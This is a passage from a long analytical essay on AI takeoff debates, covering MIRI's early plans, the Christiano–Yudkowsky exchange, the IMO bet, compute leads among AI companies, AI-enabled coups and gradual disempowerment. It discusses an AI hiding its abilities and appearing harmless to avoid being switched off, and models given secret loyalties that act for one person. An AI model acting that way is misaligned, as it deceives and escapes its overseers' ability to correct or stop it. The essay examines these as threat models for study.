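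Soares believes that events have confirmed this conclusion. AlphaZero far surpassed human Go players without rewriting its own code, so AI needed even less self-improvement to surpass people than Yudkowsky had claimed. Soares also thinks an AI might be able to invent deadly nanotechnology before it understands its own tangled design well enough to improve it. He concedes that a seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning, and that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. At a conference in January 2015, Soares put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to AGI at 10 to 40 percent.

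A commenter replied that this history leaves out the Singularity Institute's intention to build a seed AI, which it stated on its website around 2006. In the 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". Recursive self-improvement was therefore part of the institute's plan, as well as an argument about what AI could eventually do.

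The institute's mission statements and the 2011 video support the commenter. Soares and Bensinger may still be right about why the subject came up so often in public debates, since people can use the same idea both to persuade others and to plan their own work. But their argument that AI can far surpass people doesn't show that a small non-profit could build such an AI first, or that whoever did would control the future. The institute's strategy depended on both claims. AlphaZero, their main example, came from DeepMind, a company that could use Google's hardware.

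A related dispute concerns how ambitious MIRI was. Dai originally wrote that MIRI planned to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but he changed this to "world-altering" after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected. Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembered its strategy as making technical progress, building up a research field and helping important decision-makers think more clearly. He also saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a powerful AI anyway to use it for a protective act. Dai replied that he was mainly talking about the years before Habryka knew MIRI. He suspected that MIRI's staff had different plans and that Yudkowsky was the most eager to help build such an AI himself.

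### Dai's case against the plan

MIRI gave up on building a Friendly AI mainly because the technical problem proved too hard. Dai had opposed the plan since 2004. He argues that it would have been a bad plan even if alignment, the task of giving an AI the intended goals, had turned out to be easy.

Dai first questions how much a small team can know. MIRI was relying on its own metaethics, a theory of what moral claims are and what makes them true, which most professional philosophers might well have rejected. There could also be "illegible" safety problems, which are hard to notice or to explain to others. Dai draws a comparison with cryptography, where researchers around the world have published proofs that a method was secure and learned years later that one of the assumptions was wrong. A secretive team in a hurry would have far fewer people looking for such mistakes. He concludes that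 the team would either be too cautious to launch its AI, which would make the plan pointless, or launch it recklessly.

One commenter answered that a team can try to solve the problem without being overconfident, and not build the AI if the team fails. Experts build systems that are probably secure, even though many amateurs wrongly believe that theirs are. Dai said he would be more comfortable if thousands of leading researchers examined a design over years or decades, as they do with encryption standards. MIRI couldn't have allowed this, because its plan depended on speed and secrecy.

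Dai also objects that even a successful plan would at some point have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world. He argues that most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about it, so the team would have had to break widely held ethical rules. He cites a recent public statement demanding that nobody build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

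Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to need little hardware, replied to these points in a comment he described as 75 percent his honest opinion and 25 percent devil's advocacy. He agrees that the problems are very serious but considers them practically unavoidable. He argues that somebody will eventually build superintelligence, and that an international project would also rely on disputed philosophy, overlook hidden problems and put a few people in a position to seize power. He expects such a project to do no better than the MIRI of 2010, and probably much worse. As he understood it, the case for MIRI's plan was that it was very bad but every alternative was worse, so listing the plan's defects doesn't refute that case.

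Suppose a team believes that its AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Going first greatly reduces the danger if the next project would otherwise launch an AI with a 90 percent chance, but it is reckless if the world could instead wait 50 years and lower the risk to 1 percent. Byrnes's reply therefore depends on his belief that a long delay is impossible. Dai's deeper objection is to the team's 10 percent estimate. He warns that people tend to see themselves as good and careful and their rivals as evil and reckless. If every team reasons this way, each will conclude that it should go first.

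The last objection is that MIRI's plan encouraged others to join the race and made it harder for people who wanted to stop AI to find an audience. Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes distinguishes MIRI's attempt to build an AI from its publicity about AI's importance. He thinks the publicity probably brought powerful AI closer, although it also helped create the field of alignment research. But he doubts that anyone founded a company for fear that MIRI would build powerful AI first. DeepMind pursued a very different line of research, and he guesses that its founders expected MIRI to fail.

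Dai proposed instead to delay AI and use the time to raise human intelligence, for example through embryo selection, so that more capable people could work on the problem later. Vinge had listed a similar route in 1993. Byrnes objects that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than to make AI safe. If more of them sped up both kinds of work equally, the world would reach the same outcome sooner. Yudkowsky had also considered raising human intelligence but gave it a lower priority. He wrote that he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than improving human minds, and that he might switch jobs if somebody found a good enough way to improve them.

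Few people at the time gave much thought to slowing AI down. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes a satirical summary of these years, in which one group sets out to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness and gives up after a decade and a half. When others suggest preventing the dangerous AI instead, the group answers that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that the group may be arrogant but isn't delusional. In 2023 MIRI changed its main goal to securing an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It said it had become more pessimistic about finishing the technical work in time. Dai's argument implies that MIRI should have favored a delay from the beginning, however easy the technical work looked.

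## How expectations of a sudden jump changed

The Singularity Institute's plan to build the first superintelligence made sense only if AI improved too suddenly for anyone else to react. In 2008, Hanson was the best-known critic of that expectation. By 2018, the leading case for a gradual takeoff came from AI safety researchers who shared most of Yudkowsky's worries. Very rapid change has since become a serious forecast again, but for different reasons, and with large companies rather than a small team developing the AI.

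The word "takeoff" makes these shifts hard to follow, because people use it for four separate questions:

- How soon will very powerful AI arrive?
- How fast will AI then go from roughly human level to superintelligence?
- How local will the gains be?
- What will drive the change: a program that rewrites itself, more computing power, a new algorithm, or large numbers of AI researchers?

Someone can expect powerful AI within five years and still expect it to improve gradually, or expect a sudden jump a century from now. But when AI arrives and how suddenly it improves may affect each other. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AI arrives soon. One reason is that an early program would have fewer spare chips to spread onto (a smaller "hardware overhang").

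### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, wanted a definition of slow takeoff that people could check. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines it as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, output doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two.

World output now grows a little under 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of 19 percent, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. In the fast takeoff that Christiano rejected, annual growth jumps from 3 percent to 3,000 percent without a sustained period near 30 percent.

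Christiano's "slow" takeoff is extremely fast by historical standards. On Bostrom's scale, as AI Impacts summarizes it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one lasts months or years. Christiano expected a gap of years between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI, so his takeoff would be moderate on that scale. Several readers complained that the word "slow" suggested a calm transition. Christiano stressed that weaker AI would transform the world before superintelligence arrived, so a slower takeoff means AI has large effects earlier.

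He reasons that a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself, so before anyone could build an extremely capable AI, somebody could probably build a slightly less capable one. That weaker AI would still be enormously valuable, so people would use it, and growth would speed up before the more capable AI existed.

He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI that is great at improving AI should come after one that is mediocre at it, which should come after one that helps only a little. Each speeds up the research that leads to the next. Runaway progress is still possible, but AI would not go suddenly from contributing nothing to AI research to doing all of it.

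If Christiano is right, governments and companies will see that something extraordinary is happening before anyone has a superintelligence, and researchers will be able to test their safety methods on weaker systems. But he expected the process to take only a few years and thought people could easily use that time badly. A slow takeoff also creates problems that a fast one avoids. When several powerful AIs exist at once, a safe one has to compete with others that may be less safe. Anyone planning a pivotal act can't assume the world will stay the same until they are ready to carry it out.

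### Jumps in the history of technology

Christiano's argument assumes that technologies usually have slightly worse predecessors. AI Impacts tested this by studying several dozen technological trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. For each new record, it calculated how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If the longest bridge span had been growing by 5 meters a year and a new bridge added 600 meters, that bridge would count as a jump of 120 years.

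The researchers found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. They had looked for trends in which people suspected a jump, so the true frequency is probably lower than these counts suggest. The study is evidence that a sudden jump in AI is possible, but that technologies don't normally develop this way.

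A jump on one measure may also make little difference to anything else. The first nonstop Atlantic flight was far longer than earlier flights, yet airlines took decades to replace passenger ships. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, changed world politics within a few years. The history of technology therefore gives a rough idea of how often jumps happen, but it is a weaker guide to how much a jump in AI would matter.

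Two other critics questioned the kind of AI that the older arguments assumed. In 2019 Eric Drexler, the engineer who had proposed molecular nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes a future in which companies sell many AI services, each limited to a task such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing new software. Some services develop others. Improvement is then recursive, because AI helps produce better AI, but it happens across an industry, and no single program has to understand and rewrite itself.

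In Drexler's picture, recursive improvement can drive a takeoff without happening inside a single AI. This leaves the speed of the takeoff open, since a network of automated research services could improve very quickly. Developers have since moved toward general models that can do many of these services' jobs, which fits his picture less well. But they also run those models as thousands of separate agents, each with a limited task, which is closer to his picture than to a seed AI.

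Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, examined the classic arguments in talks and in a long interview in 2020. He thought they had received surprisingly little scrutiny given how influential they were. In his view, they tended to rest on the assumption that there would be little advanced AI until one very general system appeared. If general abilities develop gradually, people will probably meet milder versions of a problem first and have chances to correct it. Garfinkel did not conclude that AI was safe, but he argued that people who expected a disaster needed better reasons than the ones that had first persuaded them.

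### The 2021 exchange

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* introduces an online chat from 14 September 2021 in which Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find out where they disagreed. Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's view that economic growth would accelerate past 30 percent a year. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, possibly within seconds.

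He did not deny that some underlying quantity would change smoothly. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, its makers publish a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The IQ triples in both years, but only the second change matters to most people.

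Yudkowsky also gave reasons why useful AI might have little effect on economic statistics. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars worked, but a dangerous AI wouldn't wait for their approval. An AI might also hide what it can do. Suppose it has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that people can't resist. If it expects people to switch it off when they notice how capable it is, its best plan is to appear harmless for the year it takes to reach 800, and the jump would then look sudden to everyone else.

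These points weaken Christiano's definition more than his argument. World output depends on how widely people use AI as well as how capable it is, so a takeoff could count as fast only because companies were slow to adopt the earlier systems. One critic of the definition expected this, because superintelligence might arrive before weaker AI had been in use long enough to double the economy.

### Chimpanzees and missing steps

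Both men spent much of the debate on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase changed little for the rest of the world, but the second led to science and spaceships. Yudkowsky inferred that a modest change in design can suddenly make a mind much more general. Alexander calculated that the seven million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees are roughly the same fraction of the 500 million years of animal evolution as one year is of the history of AI.

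Christiano answered that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science, so an easy change that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could have gone unused for millions of years. AI companies, by contrast, look for whatever makes their products more useful. Alexander compared evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to hire a sales department. When it finally hires one, sales go from nothing to millions, but only because the company had never tried to sell its products before.

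Yudkowsky partly accepted this, but he thought the example still showed that some small changes to a mind can add ability in many areas at once. Evolution had made our ancestors better at chipping stone and outwitting each other, and the same brains turned out to be good enough to build nuclear plants. He thought AI developers might come across a change of this kind. Language models, in his view, had so far gained their range differently, by learning shallow patterns across many subjects.

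Christiano's answer explains why the human case may be unusual, but it depends on developers looking for the easy gains. He used the same idea to explain why AlphaGo overtook the best human Go players more abruptly than earlier progress had suggested. He thought too few people had worked on Go to fill in the intermediate steps. He expected that if many well-funded companies competed, they would find those steps. He and Yudkowsky therefore discussed a future in which investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. Yudkowsky mildly doubted that this would happen, because he thought regulation would make AI products hard to sell. The enormous investment since then fits Christiano's expectation better.

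### How long a mediocre self-improver lasts

Yudkowsky objected most strongly to the claim that mediocre self-improvers would provide warning. He returned to the nuclear pile, where a tiny difference in the multiplication factor determines whether the reaction dies out or grows. He also noted that people had taken only 10,000 years, almost no time by evolution's standards, to go from being poor at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. This suggested to him that a mediocre self-improving AI might come only a month before a great one.

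Alexander found Christiano's side more convincing here. An AI that helps a programmer write code already contributes to AI research, and as the tools improve, each discovery takes less human labor. Before that labor reaches zero, it should fall to a few minutes per discovery, and removing those last few minutes would make little difference. A sudden jump would require a period in which better tools bring no benefit, followed by a tool that can do everything.

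Events since 2021 support Christiano on this point. OpenAI's Codex was helping researchers program that year, and by 2026 Claude was doing much of Anthropic's research work and the company's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. AI that is mediocre at improving AI has thus existed for years, rather than a month, before any AI that is great at it. A faster phase could still follow, because the loop of AI improving AI may not yet be strong enough to sustain itself, and we don't yet know what happens once it is.

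The argument also leaves open how to predict new abilities from smooth trends. When GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared, many people thought language models had made a sudden leap. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the published debate, showed that their scores on a standard test of predicting text had mostly continued an existing trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have predicted from those scores which new abilities would appear, or when. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a trend may predict when a model will reach a given score, but that nobody knows which score corresponds to the ability to design a superweapon.

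Christiano answered that he would gladly forecast money, jobs or any test Yudkowsky preferred, and that he distrusted a theory that predicted none of them. It is fair to ask forecasters for such predictions, but Yudkowsky's complaint still matters for safety, because a smooth curve is a useful warning only if people know where on it the danger begins.

The exchange seems to have moved some readers toward Yudkowsky's view. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that a four-year doubling would come first fell by about 4 percent, to 69 percent. In an informal poll where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 meant strong agreement with Yudkowsky, the median answer rose from 5 to 7. Christiano was less certain than his role in the debate suggested, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

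### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Both men wanted to test their views with predictions, but they forecast nearly the same world until it was too late to collect on a bet. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until a sudden end. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought Christiano considered more likely than he did, including a four-year doubling of the economy and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. Christiano didn't expect training on that scale until after people had faced the main dangers of AI, but he offered to bet on training runs costing $1 billion.

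They eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematics students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano gave only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem under the same conditions.

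They scored the bet by how much probability each had put on the result. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability Christiano had, so if one won, someone who had trusted them equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won, the result would favor Christiano by a ratio of only 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84. Christiano later advised against taking these weights literally, because both had spent only a few hours on the question.

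In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six IMO problems. Neither model solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. OpenAI's model earned 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI said it had followed the rules for human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet access. A commenter on Christiano's post wrote that the prediction market on the bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favor and that Christiano confirmed it.

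Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and his estimate of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent. On the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also admitted that he had at first overestimated the difficulty and revised his forecast within a week of looking at past problems, before AI made any progress.

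The result is better evidence about how soon AI would become good at mathematics than about whether it would improve suddenly. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had solved four of the six problems, enough for silver. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that people first had to translate those problems into formal language and that some solutions took up to three days. AI systems went from four problems to five and from days to hours. That is rapid progress, but it improved on a weaker predecessor, as Christiano's general argument would suggest.

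Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found the medals even less informative. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. With a different set of problems, the same models could have missed the medal or revealed much more about their abilities. Christiano had expected luck in the choice of problems to matter. He had also warned that the bet was relevant to few of the deeper questions, because little money had gone into automatic theorem proving.

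### Did deep learning vindicate Yudkowsky?

A few days before he met Christiano, Yudkowsky revisited his older debate with Hanson in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript from September 2021. He wrote that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own was. He had been surprised by how simple a design could produce general abilities and how quickly those abilities grew with more computing power.

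This changed part of his view. He could now imagine developers scaling an AI to human level or somewhat beyond without any recursive self-improvement, and he found it more plausible that AI would stay at that level for a while before a "foom". In 2008 he had focused on self-improvement because it was his best answer to Hanson, and had overlooked a more boring way for AI to improve quickly. He still expected a sufficiently smart AI to improve itself explosively if people lost control of it.

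The part of the claim about the simplicity of the design holds up well. Large language models became general with a simpler architecture than even Yudkowsky had thought necessary, and without the hand-built stores of knowledge that Hanson had defended.

But Hanson and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about who would make the progress and how many others would take part. General abilities grew over years, in a series of models that everyone could watch, and several companies stayed close to each other. The leading models also needed far more chips than a small team could afford. This part of the record is closer to Hanson's expectations, and the record as a whole doesn't fit on a single scale from Hanson to Yudkowsky. One commenter similarly called deep learning mostly orthogonal to the axis between them, because it contradicted both men's models in different ways.

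Yudkowsky's comparison therefore works for one of the four questions and is misleading on the other three. Progress relied more on computing power than either man had emphasized, came sooner than many critics expected, and spread across an industry. Nobody has reached superintelligence, so it is still unknown how fast the last stretch will be.

### Gradual and very fast

Davidson's 2023 model showed that a gradual takeoff need not be reassuring. According to Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, it predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with AI far beyond human ability following within another year. Alexander compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is dangerous even though each point on the slope is only slightly lower than the one before.

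*AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write, describes an even faster change. A leading company has AI that matches its best programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Automated researchers running in the company's data centers cause the acceleration. The speed is close to what Yudkowsky imagined when he allowed for a takeoff of months, but the scenario no longer involves a small team with modest hardware.

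When the forecasters graded the scenario early in 2026, they judged that the trends they could measure had advanced about two thirds as fast as predicted. This slower progress implies that the takeoff would start later. It is weaker evidence about how long the takeoff would last, because most of the acceleration in the scenario happens only after AI can do most of the research.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the forecasters' organization, the AI Futures Project, expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, a wider range than its best-known title suggests. It adds that the underlying model contains no discontinuities, only curves that rise very steeply. Someone who expects a takeoff to last months can therefore accept nearly all of Christiano's case against a sudden jump.

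### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this forecast in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish new methods, such as a better language model, from the products built with them and from the spread of those products through society. Each stage has its own pace, so a sudden improvement in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

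Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, productivity gains were hard to find, because factories first had to change their layout and the way people worked. The two see similar delays with AI. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

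Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to learn slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself in hours, but developers of self-driving cars spent two decades collecting experience on real roads, because the cars had to be safe enough at each stage before developers could move to the next. Much of what an organization knows is not written down, so developers may have to repeat this process in each industry. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement begins.

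The AI Futures Project agrees that there is no single moment but disputes the limits on speed. It argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so learning to drive need not take two decades. Today's AI needs far more examples than a person does, but the forecasters see no reason why it always should, or why improvement should stop at the human level.

They also argue that the most eager users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialized software for predicting blood infections, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The American military signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in July 2025, more than a year before similar contracts occur in the *AI 2027* scenario.

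These figures show that people will try a useful tool without waiting for their institutions. They don't refute the point about electricity, because they measure how many people use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how much of the work changes. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan counts as a user even if the rest of the hospital works as it did before.

The two sides disagree more deeply about whether a takeoff needs the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they expect AI's benefits and dangers to come from its use in the world. The AI Futures Project thinks a takeoff only needs AI companies to use AI themselves. Those companies face few regulations and adopt their own models immediately, so AI could become superintelligent in the laboratory while hospitals are still changing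 their routines, and could then help remove the obstacles to adoption elsewhere. Slow adoption outside AI companies is therefore good evidence about when the economy will change, but weaker evidence about how quickly a company could improve its models.

### How AI researchers judge the argument

In surveys of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, AI Impacts asked about the feedback loop. Respondents judged the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years, because better AI would speed up work on AI itself.

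In 2022 the median respondent gave this argument "about even" odds of being broadly correct. That year 54 percent gave it at least even odds, compared with 51 percent in 2016, several generations of language models earlier. The question did not cover how soon AI might do all that research or whether one project would keep the gains. The argument's five-year period is also far longer than the weeks or hours of the 2000s picture, so a respondent could accept the argument and still reject a foom.

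## Who would gain power if the loop needs large data centers

In the 2000s picture, one project wins because its AI improves itself in private, within weeks, on computers the project already has. If the loop instead needs large data centers, many staff and billions of dollars, a small unknown team can't win this way. The costs leave only a handful of companies that could still win, along with the governments that can regulate, supply or seize them. The important questions are then whether one of these few can pull away from the others, and who would be giving its AI orders if it did.

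### How close the rivals are

Since early 2024, no model has stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index at each point since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

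These figures make the companies look closer than they are, because Epoch AI tracks the leading model rather than the leading company. It counted a change of leader in December 2024 when o1 replaced o1-mini, although both are OpenAI models. Together they kept OpenAI in front for 194 days before a rival passed it. On the other hand, Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one that could be noise.

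Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close behind. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or by six months under a stricter definition of catching up. The true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time came from the United States.

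The value of such leads depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every year, a company that is seven weeks ahead is about 10 percent more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, the company is three times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 128 times. The close race of the past two years is therefore reassuring only as long as progress stays near its present speed.

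### Why leads have been short

Developers that are behind can learn from the leaders by reading published research, hiring people who worked on earlier models, and training their own models on the answers of better ones. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scores about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's model took about a seventh as much computation to train, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. DeepSeek may have found some of the savings itself, but it also already knew that a model this good was possible and roughly what kind of model it was. Even the reduced amount of computation was far beyond a small team's means, so this spread of knowledge mainly helps other large organizations keep up.

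Large clusters are also hard to hide. A hundred thousand GPUs that draw 700 watts each use 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 60,000 American homes. The owner needs land, permits, a connection to the power grid and a supplier who will sell the chips. This weakens Yudkowsky's defense of a two-year takeoff, which relied on secrecy. A government today can find the data center long before a takeoff starts there, and can cut off its power or chip supply.

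But a government that knows where a data center is doesn't necessarily know what the software in it can do. It might also, as Shulman expected, take over the cluster instead of shutting it down. In that case, the data center's visibility would change who wins, but there could still be a single winner.

### What could make a lead last

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, estimates that the computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. A company that starts level with the leaders but can only double its computing power each year would have less than a tenth as much as they do after three years. The number of serious competitors could therefore fall even if every research idea leaks.

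Chips will also matter more as AI does more of the research. Suppose AI does all the research at two companies with equally good software, but one company has twice as many chips and can therefore run twice as many AI researchers. If this makes its progress 41 percent faster, as in one of the earlier examples, it doubles the efficiency of its software every 8.5 months, while its rival takes 12. After five doublings it is about a year and a half ahead, provided that each doubling takes as long as the last and nothing leaks. Today a smaller company can partly make up for a lack of chips by hiring better people. This will help less when the researchers are programs and their number depends on the chips.

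The leader could also stop selling its best model. Companies now have a strong reason to release their models because customers' payments help buy the next chips. But chips used to serve customers aren't available for research. If the research becomes valuable enough, and investors or a government will pay for it, a company may prefer to keep both the model and the chips for itself. Rivals would then be unable to train on the model's answers and might not know what was possible. Anthropic has already redacted METR's assessment, partly to keep rivals from learning from it.

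Accelerating progress would also widen the leader's advantage, as in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds several ways the leader could make a temporary lead permanent without attacking anyone. It could buy up rare minerals or the best sites for power stations before others see their value, file huge numbers of patents, or influence regulations in its favor. It could also claim resources in space.

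The paper's case for rapid change doesn't depend on a self-improving loop. In its conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches humanity's total research effort, and better software doesn't set off a loop. Efficiency gains and more chips still increase AI's research effort about fivefold a year, enough to fit over 300 years of technological progress, at today's rate, into a decade. According to the paper, experiments and equipment would slow this down, but the decade would probably still bring at least a century's worth of progress.

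To dominate other countries, the leader would have to turn its research into factories, energy or weapons. The paper predicts that robots will eventually build more robots and factories, so that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. If one country starts with a quarter of world output and doubles it every year while everyone else grows by 3 percent, it produces more than the rest of the world combined after about 20 months. A company that starts with half a percent needs eight years at the same growth rate. A state with a large economy is much better placed than a company to turn a lead in AI into lasting power, and the state can also take over the company's decisions.

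Other countries would probably see an industrial expansion on this scale, but they might have little time to agree on a response. At ten times its actual speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A country that expects to fall permanently behind also has a reason to attack while it still can, so war could break out before any country's lead becomes decisive.

### People who use AI to seize power

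The 2000s debate was mainly about what a superintelligence would do with its power. A newer argument is about people using obedient AI to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse an illegal order or warn others about it. If AI can do their jobs, someone who wants to seize power no longer has to persuade them.

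Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 take part is about 1 percent. Twenty copies of one AI model don't offer the same protection, because they have the same training and will mostly respond to an order in the same way. For the same reason, a model that reliably refuses to help with a coup would refuse in every copy.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that answers only to him. Someone inside a company could give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve all its users but acts for one person when it matters. That AI might pass the loyalty on to any successors it helps train. A few people could also have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a takeover, break into military computers or design weapons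 while their opponents have nothing comparable.

Close competition between companies mainly reduces the danger of one company's leaders having exclusive access to the best model. If a rival will have an equally good model in seven weeks, they have little time to exploit their own. Competition helps much less against a president who commands an automated army, since that army only has to be stronger than his opponents at home. Models with secret loyalties could spread even in a market with several suppliers, if one of them sells such a model to the army, the police and the ministries.

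A coup also requires much less than a singleton, since it needs control of only one country, and AI well below superintelligence might be enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore expects the danger of a human takeover to come earlier than that of an AI takeover, because AI would find it easier to take power with the help of people who already have some. Making AI obedient doesn't remove the danger of a human takeover and may increase it. Someone who replaces an army with AI also has few people left to keep the AI in check, so if the AI has goals of its own, the coup gives it an opportunity to pursue them.

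A coup still needs people, because armies consist mostly of humans and AI can't yet do most of their physical work. The paper suggests that a company at the technological frontier might build an automated army from scratch, but this depends on the industrial expansion the paper forecasts. It is more plausible that a ruler would gradually automate an army he already commands.

### Losing power without a winner

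People could also lose power without anybody seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions to hand tasks to AI because it does them better or more cheaply than a person. This path needs no sudden jump in capability, no leading project and no plot among AIs.

The argument starts with why economies and governments serve people. Votes and consumer choices play a part, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: these institutions can't work without people. Labor has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. Companies pay people because they need workers, and those wages give companies a reason to produce what people want.

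If AI does the work, most of that money no longer reaches workers. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Students and employers stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which makes people even less competitive. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens or educate them. Each of these changes could make the others harder to reverse, because companies that profit from replacing people can use those profits to influence politics and culture.

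Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay rich through shares or government payments but lose their influence over the economy. In the worse outcome, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is growing quickly. If people's incomes doubled while land and energy prices rose tenfold, they could buy only a fifth as much of either, although official figures might show a boom.

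One objection is that voters would notice and demand a share of the gains while they still had the power to get it. Governments already tax companies and pay pensions to people who don't work. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the growing economic power of AI companies would weaken this remedy before people needed it most. That may happen, but they describe a mechanism without measuring its strength. People would also lose their influence over many years, so they could change course several times. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If public resistance slows AI progress, people would lose influence more slowly, or stop losing it.

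Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a group of AIs might cut humans out even if no project pulled ahead. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome that requires no agreement among the AIs. If they are right, competition doesn't protect people, because it pushes each company and government to hand over more decisions to AI. A few companies with comfortable profits could afford to keep people in charge or spend more on safety, while companies in a crowded market might not survive the extra cost. Measures to prevent a single winner can therefore make gradual disempowerment more likely.

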